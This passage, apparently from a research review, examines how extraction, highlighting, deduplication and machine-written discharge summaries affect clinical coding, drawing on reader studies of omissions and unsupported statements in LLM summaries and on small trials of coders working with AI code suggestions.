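This is better evidence than 20 highlighted notes about how much text matters. The classifier lost less than one point when it had about a fifth of the words and four to six points when it had about a tenth. Shuffling the extracted terms lowered the score by 1.5 points, so their order carries information too. But these results are for a classifier, and nobody has tested whether a human coder can work from such a list. Professional coders also hadn't checked the annotations used to train the extraction models.

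Extraction would be riskier on a whole record than on a discharge summary. For the invented patient, the rules would keep the emergency doctor's "suspected sepsis", labelled as possible, and delete the attending physician's statement that she did not have it. A coder reading the list would see that sepsis was suspected but not that it was ruled out. To prevent this, the program would have to keep ruled-out diagnoses, or at least link them to the earlier mention.

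Highlighting leaves the notes unchanged and marks the passage that supports each suggested code. Douglas and colleagues compared their software's highlights with passages that professional coders had marked in MDACE, the recoded MIMIC-III charts. About 65% matched exactly, whether the classifier had read the full text or the extracted terms. With extracted terms, the highlight was longer than the coder's in 20% of cases and shorter in 7%. With full text, it was longer in 10% and shorter in 20%. The longer highlights often included useful detail, such as "Viral Pneumonia" where the coder had marked only "Pneumonia".

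These percentages cover only codes that the software got right. Douglas and colleagues also checked 200 codes that counted as wrong, and the highlighted text fully supported 45% of them. Some of these codes may be for conditions that the hospital's coders missed, though the check didn't establish whether the conditions were reportable.

A hospital could also delete only the duplicated text. Cahoon and colleagues' program does this using the record system's logs of which text came from a template or an earlier note. It cut the complete charts of 1,000 Stanford patients by 47.3%. In other groups of patients, language models' accuracy in looking up facts such as past illnesses hardly changed when they used the shortened notes. The program was meant to reduce computing costs, but coders could read the shortened notes too. Because it keeps only the first copy of a repeated passage, a coder might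 not see that a doctor had repeated "possible pneumonia" on the day of discharge, which makes the diagnosis reportable under American rules.

Highlighting, extraction and removing duplicates all keep the clinicians' words. A summary replaces them with new sentences, any of which could be wrong. But it can connect a test result from one note with a diagnosis in another, which a list of extracted phrases doesn't do.

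### The cost of a missing fact

If a summary keeps 95% of the facts in the record that should be coded, and a coder who reads only the summary codes 90% of those facts, the coder's recall is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, or 85.5%. Reading the summary more carefully could raise recall to 95% at most, because the summary omits the other 5% of the facts.

Going back to the record changes the sum. If s is the share of facts the summary keeps, c the share of those that the coder codes, and b the share of the omitted facts that the coder finds in the record, then

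recall = s × c + (1 − s) × b

With s = 0.95, c = 0.90 and b = 0.50, recall is 88%. If the coder searches the record as effectively as the summary (b = 0.90), recall returns to 90%, but the coder has then read the whole record and saved little time.

A summary that omits facts could still improve coding. The Scottish audit found that coders had missed around 20% of common conditions, a recall of about 80%. If a summary kept 95% of the facts, a coder could match that recall by coding 84% of its contents (0.80 / 0.95), and might well do better when reading one page instead of fifty. An experiment would have to test whether coders do. The 95% is only an illustration, because Bi and colleagues' marks of 0, 0.5 and 1 don't give the share of facts that a summary keeps.

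Even if summaries keep 95% of the facts on average, many stays can still be missing at least one. MIMIC stays have about 14 codes each. If each code depended on one fact, and each fact independently had a 95% chance of reaching the summary, all 14 facts would reach it in only about 49% of stays (0.95^14). Whether a missing fact changed the payment would depend on which fact it was.

### Coding from a summary that nobody has signed

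In the United States, coders can't base a code on a machine-written summary that no clinician has signed. With a few exceptions, CMS and NCHS accept a diagnosis only from a provider, and a language model isn't one. A coder may use the summary to find information, but must still review the record and base each code on a clinician's note.

This matters most when a summary contains a diagnosis that no one made. Coders may not infer a diagnosis from the text, as *Experimental Evaluation and Development of a Silver-Standard for the MIMIC-III Clinical Coding* points out, but a model might infer one when it writes the summary. If the kidney specialist had never seen the invented patient, a model could still write "acute kidney injury" because her creatinine rose from 1.4 to 2.3. That might be medically right, but a coder who copied it onto the claim would be reporting the software's diagnosis. The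 coder should send the doctor a query instead.

The query can't simply repeat the summary's wording. HCC Buddy's *Draft ACDIS/AHIMA brief* (2026) describes proposed guidelines under which any message that offers a doctor a specific diagnosis for a specific patient counts as a query, even if the software calls it a "nudge" or an "alert". People would remain accountable for queries written by software. These queries would also have to cite where in the record each clinical finding appears, so a summary that doesn't cite its sources would be a poor basis for one.

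When a model drafts the discharge summary and a clinician signs it, however, the document becomes the clinician's own, and coders may use it like any other. Medicare requires a clinician's signature on records that AI or dictation software has transcribed, according to *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* by LeadingAge, an American association of care providers for older people. Similarly, under CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements*, doctors who rely on medical students' notes don't have to rewrite them but must review, sign and date them. Insurers can enforce signature requirements in audits. Humana, a large American insurer, tells providers that its reviewers will disregard documentation with a missing or illegible signature.

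A signature makes the clinician responsible for the text but doesn't prove that the clinician read it. If a model changes "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" in the draft and the doctor signs without noticing, the coder can't tell from the chart that this happened, as HCC Buddy points out. In an American hospital the code may be the same either way if the words are in the final diagnosis, but in England the patient would get a pneumonia code instead of codes for symptoms. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls human validation of AI-assisted coding essential. The document defends hospitals against accusations of upcoding, but the association is also one of the four organisations that approve the American coding guidelines. To validate a signed summary, the coder would have to compare it with the notes the model used, and the hospital would have to give the coder time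 to do that.

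## Omissions and false statements in machine-written summaries: reader studies

In reader studies, doctors have compared many machine-written summaries with the notes they were based on, counting omissions and false statements and often grading how much harm each error could do. They judge the summary as a document for the next clinician, so they give little weight to some errors that matter to coders.

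### Marking a summary against the notes

Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, developed a detailed marking scheme. They trained a model on records from a New York hospital and had it write the hospital course for 29 admissions of patients with HIV, who often have several other illnesses. They then highlighted each element of the summaries, such as a condition, a drug, a procedure or an action like "discharged to home". Six doctors searched the notes for each element and marked it as follows:

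- *Not in notes*, if the notes never mention it.
- *Incorrect*, if the notes mention it but the summary gets a detail wrong.
- *Missing*, if the summary leaves out something important about it.

They also marked each incorrect or missing element as critical if the mistake could harm the patient's present or future treatment, and as minor otherwise.

An average summary had 27 elements, and 18% of them had an error. The doctors marked 11% as incorrect, 4% as not in the notes and 3% as missing. They judged 57% of the incorrect elements critical, compared with 37% of the missing ones. Many incorrect elements joined facts that did not belong together, such as an antibiotic and the wrong reason for giving it. The model is long out of date, but later researchers have used similar error categories.

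The 3% figure for "missing" elements covers only missing details about things the summary does mention. If a summary never mentions the hypothetical pneumonia patient's kidney injury, there is no element to mark. To find a dropped diagnosis, a reader has to start from the notes and work out what the summary should have included, which takes much longer.

### Why word-overlap scores miss these errors

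Because doctors' time is expensive, researchers often use automatic scores such as ROUGE, the word-overlap measure that Bi and colleagues distrusted. If the doctor wrote "She was treated for pneumonia and sepsis was ruled out" and the model wrote "She was treated for pneumonia and sepsis", all seven of the model's words are among the doctor's ten, so the F1 for single words is 0.82. "Pneumonia, treated with antibiotics; no sepsis" is true but scores only 0.38.

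*Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (Rodrigues and Lopes, 2025) compared Mistral, Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on MIMIC-III notes. When the models were given one worked example, Gemini had the highest single-word overlap with the doctors' summaries, at 30.9% against 22.3% for GPT-4. A clinical expert who read the summaries of three admissions preferred GPT-4, which scored 3 out of 5 for correctness each time, while Gemini scored 2. Three admissions are too few to rank models, and Rodrigues and Lopes call this evaluation preliminary. The expert also found that no model reliably included everything in the doctors' summaries, partly because some of it was missing from the notes.

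Other automatic measures compare the summary directly with the notes. Adams and colleagues tested several against the marks given by the doctors in their study, and one of the better ones reached a correlation of 0.54. These measures were best at detecting statements that were not in the notes and failed to detect missing details. They also tended to give copied text high scores, although copied text can be false. In one summary, the model copied "Rest - as per assessment" from an earlier note, although the patient was by then gravely ill.

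### Counting the physicians' errors too

A model's error count means little without a physician's count for comparison. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) covered 100 stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the narrative part of each discharge summary from the earlier notes. Two hospital doctors independently checked the model's narrative and the original physician's against all those notes, without knowing which was which. A third person merged the errors that both had reported.

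*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* reports a similar comparison of ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. The table gives the average number of errors per document in both studies.

| Study and writer | Omissions | Inaccuracies | Unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge narratives: GPT-4 Turbo | 1.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 |
| Discharge narratives: physicians | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
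| Poisoning records: GPT-5.1 | 1.45 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Poisoning records: DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.62 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Poisoning records: physicians | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.28 |

In both studies the models left out about twice as many facts as the physicians but did not make up more. Some of the physicians' unsupported statements may be true, because a doctor can know things that are not in the notes. GPT-5.1 is much newer than GPT-4 Turbo, but the two studies' documents were too different to show whether omissions are becoming rarer.

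Williams and colleagues also had the doctors grade each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7, where 1 is emotional distress or inconvenience and 4 is permanent harm. Errors averaged about 1.3 for both the model and the physicians. Eleven errors scored 4 or more, six by the model and five by physicians, and ten of the eleven were omissions. The doctors rated the model's narratives as more harmful overall, at 0.84 against 0.36, probably because they contained more errors. Both averages are very low. The doctors rated the two sets of narratives about equal in overall quality.

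These were fairly easy cases, because the researchers left out patients who moved between specialties and stays with more than 31,000 tokens of notes. Potential harm to the patient is also a poor guide to coding errors. A summary that said "stage 3 chronic kidney disease" instead of "stage 3b" would probably score 0 for harm, but the coder would assign N18.30 instead of N18.32.

### Comparisons that point the other way

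Doctors at New York University's hospitals judged a language model's summaries to be more complete than those written by physicians. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested a model built into the hospital's record system on 100 admissions of four to eight days. Residents spent ten minutes with each patient's record, then had three minutes to improve each hospital-course summary without knowing whether a physician or the model had written it. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'.

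Senior doctors then compared the edited versions. On a ten-point scale, they favoured the model's by 3.0 points for completeness and the physicians' by about 1 point for freedom from unsupported statements. The total scores did not differ significantly. Some unsupported statements therefore remained after editing by a resident who had just read the record. The completeness result could differ from San Francisco's because of the editing, the software or how thoroughly each hospital's physicians write, and the two studies can't separate these effects.

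The largest of these comparisons, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026), covered 292 pairs of summaries from 16 departments of a Dutch hospital. It tested a GPT-4o-based tool from Epic, which makes electronic record systems. Clinicians scored the model's summaries lower than the physicians' for completeness and about the same for correctness. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the model's summaries, compared with 95.5% of the physicians'. The model's summaries averaged 124 words, compared with 204 for the physicians'.

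The reviewers noticed no unsupported statements, but they did not have the patients' records, so they could not have caught plausible ones. They could notice an omission only if something in the summary, or in the other version, suggested it. Mehri and colleagues looked more closely at the 20 model summaries with the lowest completeness scores and found that five lacked the diagnosis or working diagnosis.

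Models do better on shorter tasks. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers rated a model's one-line summaries above the physicians' for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary-care records, clinicians found 11 errors in the model's summaries and 12 in those by other clinicians. In one of the model's errors, it wrote that a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's control was worsening, when the doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the lower dose.

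### Error rates per sentence

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, counted errors by the sentence. They had GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of 25 mock primary-care consultations, using 18 versions of the prompt or software, which gave 450 notes. Two doctors checked whether the transcript supported each sentence of the note and whether the note included each sentence of the transcript. A senior clinician settled disagreements. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

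| | Unsupported statements | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |
| Errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that unsupported statements are more likely than omissions to cause harm. This is true per error, but omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major unsupported statements by more than three to one. The two error rates also have different denominators. The omission rate is calculated over the whole consultation, much of which is small talk that nobody would write down, and this lowers the rate.

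Thirty per cent of the unsupported statements were negations, meaning they contradicted something said in the consultation. Asgari and colleagues found these the most worrying because a reader without the transcript can't tell which version is true.

The error rates also depended heavily on the prompt. In one series of experiments, better instructions cut major omissions from 61 to none across the 25 notes. Having the model list the facts before writing the note led to 25 major unsupported statements, compared with 4 for a single prompt. The researchers were improving their own product and repeatedly tested it on the same 25 transcripts, so the best results may not carry over to other consultations, or to records of hospital stays, which are much longer than a conversation with a family doctor.

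Published rates of error vary widely because studies count them in many different ways. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies, cites a review of 30 studies in which the rate of unsupported statements ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%. Only one of the 30 analysed the risk to patients.

### Summaries in live use

At Stanford, 11 hospital doctors used machine-drafted hospital courses for ten weeks in 2025. The software, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote a new draft for each patient every night and emailed it to the doctor. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, the doctors used the drafts in 57% of 384 discharges and gave feedback on 100 summaries. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and unsupported statements in two. They judged 88 incapable of causing harm even if left unedited. They rated one as likely to cause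 moderate harm, but two investigators reviewed it and decided it posed no risk.

Newer software may partly explain why these rates look much better than San Francisco's average of 1.75 omissions per narrative, but the studies also found errors in different ways. The Stanford doctors reported what they noticed during a working day, while the San Francisco readers had been trained to search the notes for errors. The Stanford doctors had also chosen to use 88 of the 100 summaries, so their feedback provides little information about those they rejected.

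The omissions at Stanford were mostly of three kinds. Some drafts left out the plans for stable chronic conditions, some did not fully convey doubt about a diagnosis or the competing possibilities, and some gave too little emphasis to important details. The doctors could spot these omissions and did not think they affected immediate care. A coder might need the plans for chronic conditions to report secondary diagnoses, and the doubt about a diagnosis to apply the rules on uncertain diagnoses.

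Clinicians elsewhere have also found errors in drafts they were using. In the pilot behind *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used software that drafts notes by listening to clinic visits, and they reviewed 356 of its 7,545 notes. According to *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of such tools, the physicians found omissions in 18% of the notes they reviewed, unsupported statements in 11.5%, and an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected in 5.3%. The review also covers a rehabilitation service where software cut the median time for a discharge summary from 23 minutes to 10. Nine of the 11 summaries checked for safety had at least one error that a therapist needed to verify.

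### Two errors in the invented patient's summary

Suppose a model summarises the invented pneumonia patient's stay and her attending physician signs the summary. It might omit her acute kidney injury, or say she had sepsis, which her doctors had ruled out. Either error would be major under Asgari and colleagues' definition. The table shows the codes a coder would assign if they trusted the summary.

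| What the summary does | Codes, principal diagnosis first | DRG |
|---|---|---|
| Gets both facts right | J18.9, N17.9, E11.22, N18.32 | 194 |
| Drops the kidney injury | J18.9, E11.22, N18.32 | 195 |
| States sepsis as fact | A41.9, J18.9, N17.9, E11.22, N18.32 | 871 |

In the second row, the stay moves to a lower-paid group, but the three remaining codes are all correct, so a coder who checked each one against the notes would find nothing wrong.

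The family doctor would also miss the kidney injury. The summary would list her stage 3b kidney disease, which the doctor already knew about, but give no reason to repeat the blood test soon. If her kidneys had not recovered, months might pass before anyone noticed. The doctor might recommend ibuprofen for the chest pain that can follow pneumonia, and the ibuprofen could injure her kidneys again. The doctor might also use her usual creatinine of 1.4 to calculate the dose of a drug that the kidneys clear, and give her too much.

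In the third row, the false sepsis becomes the principal diagnosis and moves the stay to a much higher-paid group. A coder who checked the notes might stop reading at the emergency doctor's "suspected sepsis", while one who read on to day two would have to query the attending physician. If the model had also linked the two problems by writing "sepsis with acute kidney injury", the coder might add a code for severe sepsis, sepsis that has damaged an organ.

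The false history could stay with the patient. Her family doctor might put sepsis on her problem list, and the next hospital might copy it from there. A doctor who later sees her with a fever might admit her or give her stronger antibiotics than she needs, believing that an ordinary infection had once nearly killed her. Someone would have to find the attending physician's note from day two to correct the history.

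### Why an omission is harder to notice

False statements in a summary are easier for coders to catch than omissions. If a summary wrongly lists sepsis, a diagnosis well known to auditors, the coder can search the record for it. If it leaves out a kidney injury, the coder can find the injury only by reading the notes, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. *For the record*, a review of note-writing software, makes the same point about clinicians, who have to recognise what is absent to catch an omission.

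There is little direct evidence. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), six physicians wrote emergency discharge notes with a model's help. An audit of 50 drafts found one unsupported statement, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

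The audit also found six omissions. When the same physicians wrote notes for those patients by hand, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that the items were unimportant. It could also mean that physicians and models overlook the same things, in which case a physician's review would not help much in catching omissions.

The New York result shows that readers also miss some false statements. The treating physician can easily reject a splint that nobody applied, but a false statement that the patient had sepsis is harder to reject when a colleague did suspect it, especially for a coder who never met the patient. None of these studies used coders as readers, so it isn't known how many omissions or false statements they would catch.

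### Checking each sentence against its source

Software can help by linking each sentence of a summary to the note it came from. The Stanford drafts came from MedAgentBrief, a system that Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues had tested earlier on 30 patients (*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, 2026). The model first writes a draft from the admission note and the last progress note. It then works through the other notes in date order, adding what seems important and tagging each new statement with the number of its source note so that readers can find the note. Finally, it rereads the summary to remove unsupported claims.

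Senior physicians chose three key facts for each patient, such as a new critical diagnosis, and ten language models voted on whether each summary contained them. With GPT-4o, the step-by-step method raised the share of key facts included from 48% to 65%. The summaries contradicted between 10% and 25% of the key facts, depending on the system.

The ten models judged about as well as a physician. Seven physicians judged the same summaries, and their majority vote set the standard. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

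κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

On the GPT-4o summaries, the models scored 0.81 against the physicians' majority, while a single physician averaged 0.67 against the other six. Both figures are uncertain because they come from only 30 patients. On summaries written with DeepSeek-R1, the models were ahead by only 0.02.

For coding, the method's weakness is that physicians picked the key facts from the original discharge summary. The invented patient's attending physician had left the kidney injury out of hers, so it would not have been on the list, and a machine-written summary that omitted it could still have scored full marks. Grolleau and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect the omission of a fact that nobody listed beforehand.

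*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) does not need a list. The system splits the summary into single claims, searches the patient's whole record for relevant passages, and has a language model judge whether they support each claim. Grolleau and colleagues object that the record can be outdated or wrong, and that the system does not identify which facts matter most. The sepsis error shows the first problem, because a search that returned only the emergency note would seem to support the false claim. Adams and colleagues give a similar warning about old laboratory results. A matching value is reassuring, but only the full sequence of results shows whether it is still true.

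Checking the claims in a summary can't reveal omissions, because omitted facts aren't there to check. In *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues (2025) present a separate method that represents the source and the summary as vectors and uses statistical models to flag what seems to have been lost. They tested it on a French dataset validated by medical experts, and call its performance satisfactory compared with checkers that rely on GPT models. It takes little computing power to run, but has not been tested on whole hospital records.

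For coding, a simpler check may be enough. A program could list every diagnosis in the clinicians' notes and show the coder any that the summary leaves out, such as the invented patient's kidney injury. The coder would still have to open the notes to see whether a doctor had later ruled any out.

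## Coders working with AI suggestions: controlled trials

A controlled trial of a coding tool compares coding done with and without it, by either the same coders or different ones. Unlike benchmark tests, such a trial can show whether the tool saves time and whether coders using it produce better codes. Few such trials exist. Of the 11 studies of administrative and documentation work that Strong and colleagues reviewed, only three measured time objectively. The three most detailed coding trials took place in Taiwan, Scandinavia and China, and their results come from 34 people in total.

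### Ten coders in Taiwan

The largest trial, *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM*, ran at a medical centre in Kaohsiung from October to December 2024. Each week, a randomised schedule assigned each coder to work by hand or with suggestions from one of three models: a hierarchical attention network (HAN), an older kind of classifier; PubMedGPT-2, a small language model trained on medical abstracts; or BioMistral. The coders knew when a model was helping them but not which one. Eleven coders enrolled. The results exclude one who was close to retirement, refused to use the AI-assisted screen and withdrew.

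Software timed each record from when the coder opened the coding screen until they clicked "save". The researchers kept 10,688 of 12,455 discharge summaries after quality checks and dropped the fastest and slowest 2.5% of times. Coders were faster with each of the three models than by hand (P < 0.001 for each). PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, followed by BioMistral and the HAN. The article shows the size of the savings only in a bar chart.

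This result is less certain than the P values suggest. The researchers analysed the 10,688 records as independent observations, but the schedule assigned models by the week. Ten coders over 13 weeks make at most 130 coder-weeks, and records that one person codes in the same week probably take similar amounts of time. A change in Taiwan's version of ICD-10-CM also ended the trial early, before every coder had spent equal time with each model.

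A bigger problem is that the coders' use of the model grew, from 37% of summaries in October to 80% in November and 91% in December. An even rotation would have kept the figure near 75%. If the coders handled similar numbers of records each month, about two-thirds of the hand-coded records came from October, compared with less than a fifth of those coded with the model. Some of the time saved may therefore reflect practice, staffing or a different mix of patients. The researchers did not adjust for the week, and they warn against treating the times as clean estimates of the tool's effect.

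The article's abstract says the coders worked faster "while maintaining accuracy", but the main text doesn't compare the coders' accuracy with and without a model. It compares each model's codes with the codes the coders chose. On the trial's records, BioMistral's F1 was 75.4 out of 100, PubMedGPT-2's was 52.8 and the HAN's was 22.2. The coders probably chose many of their codes after seeing a model's suggestions, so any wrong suggestion they accepted would have counted as correct.

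The scores also make it unclear why coders saved time. They saved the most time with PubMedGPT-2, although its codes were much worse than BioMistral's. They even saved time with the HAN, which found only 17% of the codes they chose. Good suggestions can't explain this pattern, but practice or having fewer suggestions to check could.

The coders did report more satisfaction with the more accurate models. A short survey that appeared at random during the work drew 1,947 responses, with the most positive ratings for BioMistral and the fewest for the HAN. Coders with advanced certification, 10 to 24 years' experience or training in healthcare administration were more satisfied. Those with less than ten years' experience were less satisfied, although the researchers had expected them to like the tool most. Experienced coders may use the suggestions to check their own work, while newer ones may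 not know when to trust them. The study had only ten coders, so each of these groups contains a few people, and the researchers call the patterns exploratory.

### The discharge diagnosis as an anchor

Both hospitals in the Taiwanese study divide their discharge summaries into labelled sections under the HL7 CDA documentation standard. The Kaohsiung coders said they relied mainly on the discharge diagnosis section, but also consulted the medical history, operation note, pathology report and treatment course.

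The discharge diagnosis section was a good place to start. Every summary had one, and the hospital's doctors tended to put the diagnoses that needed codes in it. It also comes closest to what the rules require, the doctor's conclusion at the end of the stay. The medical history is less reliable for coding because it mixes active conditions with old ones that coders should not report.

The discharge diagnosis section also contained most of what the model needed. With that section alone, BioMistral scored 78.0 on earlier Kaohsiung records. Its score rose to 78.6 after the researchers removed near-duplicates from its training data, and to 79.8 when they also added the other sections. The best version scored only 63.6 at a second hospital, in Taitung, where doctors spread the relevant information more widely.

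The coder and the tool may miss the same things, such as the hypothetical pneumonia patient's kidney injury, which her attending physician left out of the discharge summary.

### Fifteen coders in Scandinavia

In *Artificial intelligence to improve clinical coding practice in Scandinavia*, coders used Easy-ICD, a tool that suggests five to seven codes for a note. It covers only digestive diseases, a chapter with 415 codes in the tool's training data. Each coder coded 20 Swedish discharge summaries online, first ten long ones (about 307 words on average) and then ten short ones (about 166). Nine coders did the long notes by hand and the short notes with the tool, and the other six did the reverse. A senior Swedish coder set the reference codes and discussed difficult cases with a Norwegian colleague.

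| | By hand | With the tool | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long notes, median time | 270 seconds | 121.5 seconds | 123 seconds faster, P < 0.001 |
| Short notes, median time | 101.5 seconds | 119 seconds | 11 seconds slower, P = 0.25 |
| Long notes, accuracy | 62% | 67% | P = 0.50 |
| Short notes, accuracy | 60% | 70% | P = 0.17 |

The 123-second difference is 46% of the time that the long notes took by hand. It doesn't match the gap between the two medians, probably because the statistical test estimates the typical difference between a time from one group and a time from the other. The accuracy results are too uncertain to show whether the tool improves or reduces accuracy. On the short notes, for example, they are compatible with an improvement of 25 percentage points or a reduction of five.

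The researchers call this a crossover trial, but nobody coded long notes both with and without the tool, so each row of the table compares different people. The notes were in Swedish, and six of the nine people who coded the long notes by hand were Norwegian, while five of the six who used the tool on them were Swedish. The mostly Norwegian group was slower on the long notes without the tool and also slower on the short notes with it, as one would expect if language explained part of the difference. Norwegians can usually read Swedish, so language is unlikely to explain all of a two-minute gap.

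Coders who saw Easy-ICD's suggestions matched the reference in only 67% to 70% of notes, although its top five suggestions had an F1 of 88 in the developers' own earlier test. The coders may have rejected correct suggestions, or the senior coder may have judged the notes differently from the hospital staff whose codes trained the tool.

Only 17 of more than 100 invited coders enrolled, and 15 provided usable data. The researchers had heard coders worry that AI would take their jobs, and they think the participants were probably more confident with new technology than most coders.

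### Nine coders in China

*Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests a system called CliniCoCo, which suggests codes, highlights the text behind them and shows similar past records. A slider sets how confident the model must be before it suggests a code. Nine people from a hospital in Jiangsu province coded the same ten records. Some used the full system, some saw its suggestions without the extra features, and some worked by hand.

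Coders using either version of the system took about 10 to 12 minutes per record, 30% to 40% less time than coders working by hand. Gao and colleagues give the average saving as 40% in their abstract. They also report that the F1 score of senior coders (more than five years' experience) rose from 72 by hand to over 93 with the full system.

This 21-point rise compares different people, because each participant used only one version. There were three levels of experience and three ways of working, so if the researchers filled every combination, each had one participant. The rise could therefore be the difference between two senior coders on ten records. The pattern across groups is more convincing, because coders at every level did better with suggestions and better still with the full system.

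To test how well coders dealt with flawed records, the researchers also made some diagnoses in the doctors' lists too vague, replaced others with wrong ones and deleted some, but left the longer notes unchanged. Coders using the full system corrected about three times as many of the missing diagnoses as coders working by hand. This is the best trial evidence that a tool can help with omissions like the invented patient's kidney injury, provided it reads the notes as well as the list.

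The interns, who had less than a year's experience, improved the most with the full system, but they still did worse than the system alone. When they reviewed its codes, they removed correct ones or added wrong ones. The more experienced coders and the system did better together than either did alone.

Other studies differ on what the tools improve. The Scandinavian article describes a 2021 Taiwanese user study in which the median F1 rose from 83 to 92 but coding took about as long as before. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) lists better coding accuracy among the benefits of AI tools. The Chinese trial and the 2021 study support the accuracy claim on a small scale, but the other two trials don't.

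### Accuracy can rise without any checking

An improvement in accuracy doesn't show that coders catch a tool's mistakes, though hospitals and software companies often say that a tool is safe because a person checks its output. Suppose a coder working alone gets 83 of every 100 codes right and a tool gets 90 right. A coder who accepted every suggestion without reading the record would also get 90 right, which would raise accuracy by seven points without catching any of the tool's ten mistakes.

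Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence against it. According to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, it leads to two kinds of error. In errors of commission, people follow wrong advice, as a coder would by accepting a sepsis code for the invented patient. In errors of omission, people fail to act because the computer did not prompt them, as a coder would by missing her kidney injury if the tool did not suggest it.

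To measure the first kind, researchers would have to plant wrong suggestions and count how many the coders accept. To measure the second, they would have to remove correct suggestions and count how many conditions the coders still find. None of the three trials did either. Gao and colleagues planted errors in the doctors' lists of diagnoses, which tests whether the tool helps coders catch a doctor's mistake. The Scandinavian researchers recorded whether coders accepted, changed or ignored each suggestion, but did not report how often coders accepted wrong ones. It may be possible to work this out from the raw data they published.

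Two earlier studies in Kaohsiung show how many errors a coder would have to catch. *Evaluating a Natural Language Processing–Driven, AI-Assisted International Classification of Diseases, 10th Revision* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the output of two models with coders' work on 2,632 stays. The better model, based on GPT-2, gave the complete correct list of codes for only 17% of stays and the right principal diagnosis for 76%. In *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups*, Lu, Liou and colleagues (2025) found that the HAN missed the principal diagnosis in 24% of stays in February 2023 and 32% in April. They left out stays with coded procedures, which are often more complicated. Newer models would need fewer corrections, but nobody has repeated the trials with them.

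### Wrong advice in other kinds of medical work

The closest evidence on automation bias comes from medical staff doing tasks other than coding. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI's advice. The advice was right for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

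| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Language models can mislead doctors in a similar way. The review of AI in psychology cites a randomised trial in which physicians followed a model's wrong diagnostic advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a web-based reader study, reports both effects. A group's average accuracy can therefore improve even when its members place harmful trust in the model.

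Coders might resist wrong suggestions better than the radiologists did. A radiologist has to judge an ambiguous image, while a coder can often open the note and see whether a doctor wrote the diagnosis. Current coding tools also make so many mistakes that coders have a reason to stay alert, but that reason weakens as the tools improve. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, highly accurate automation increases automation bias, so people are less able to notice when it fails. In that field, teaching people about the bias, showing them examples of failures and prompting them to check have had little success. Some people made errors even after opening the information that showed the advice was wrong.

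### Less time for each record

None of the trials recorded how much of each note coders read, so they don't show whether coders worked faster by reading less. The Scandinavian coders took about two minutes per note, which was enough time to read all of it. An average adult reads 307 words, the length of those notes, in little more than a minute. Discharge summaries in MIMIC are about five times as long.

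In the Chinese trial, coders using the full version of CliniCoCo took slightly longer per record than those using the version with suggestions alone, but their codes were more accurate. They may have spent the extra time looking at the highlighted text and similar records. Although this comparison is again between different people, a hospital that chose by speed alone would have picked the version that produced less accurate codes.

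A newer study, *ChatGPT-5 May Speed Up Radiology ICD-10 Coding*, compared an experienced clinician coding radiology reports by hand with another person coding them using ChatGPT-5. With the model, the median time fell by over two minutes, to a few seconds. Most of the codes were identical. Where they differed, a blinded reviewer favoured the ChatGPT-5 codes more often, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A few seconds is too short to read a radiology report and check a code, so the study mostly measured the model working alone. The reviewer looked only at disagreements, so any error that both sides made went unnoticed.

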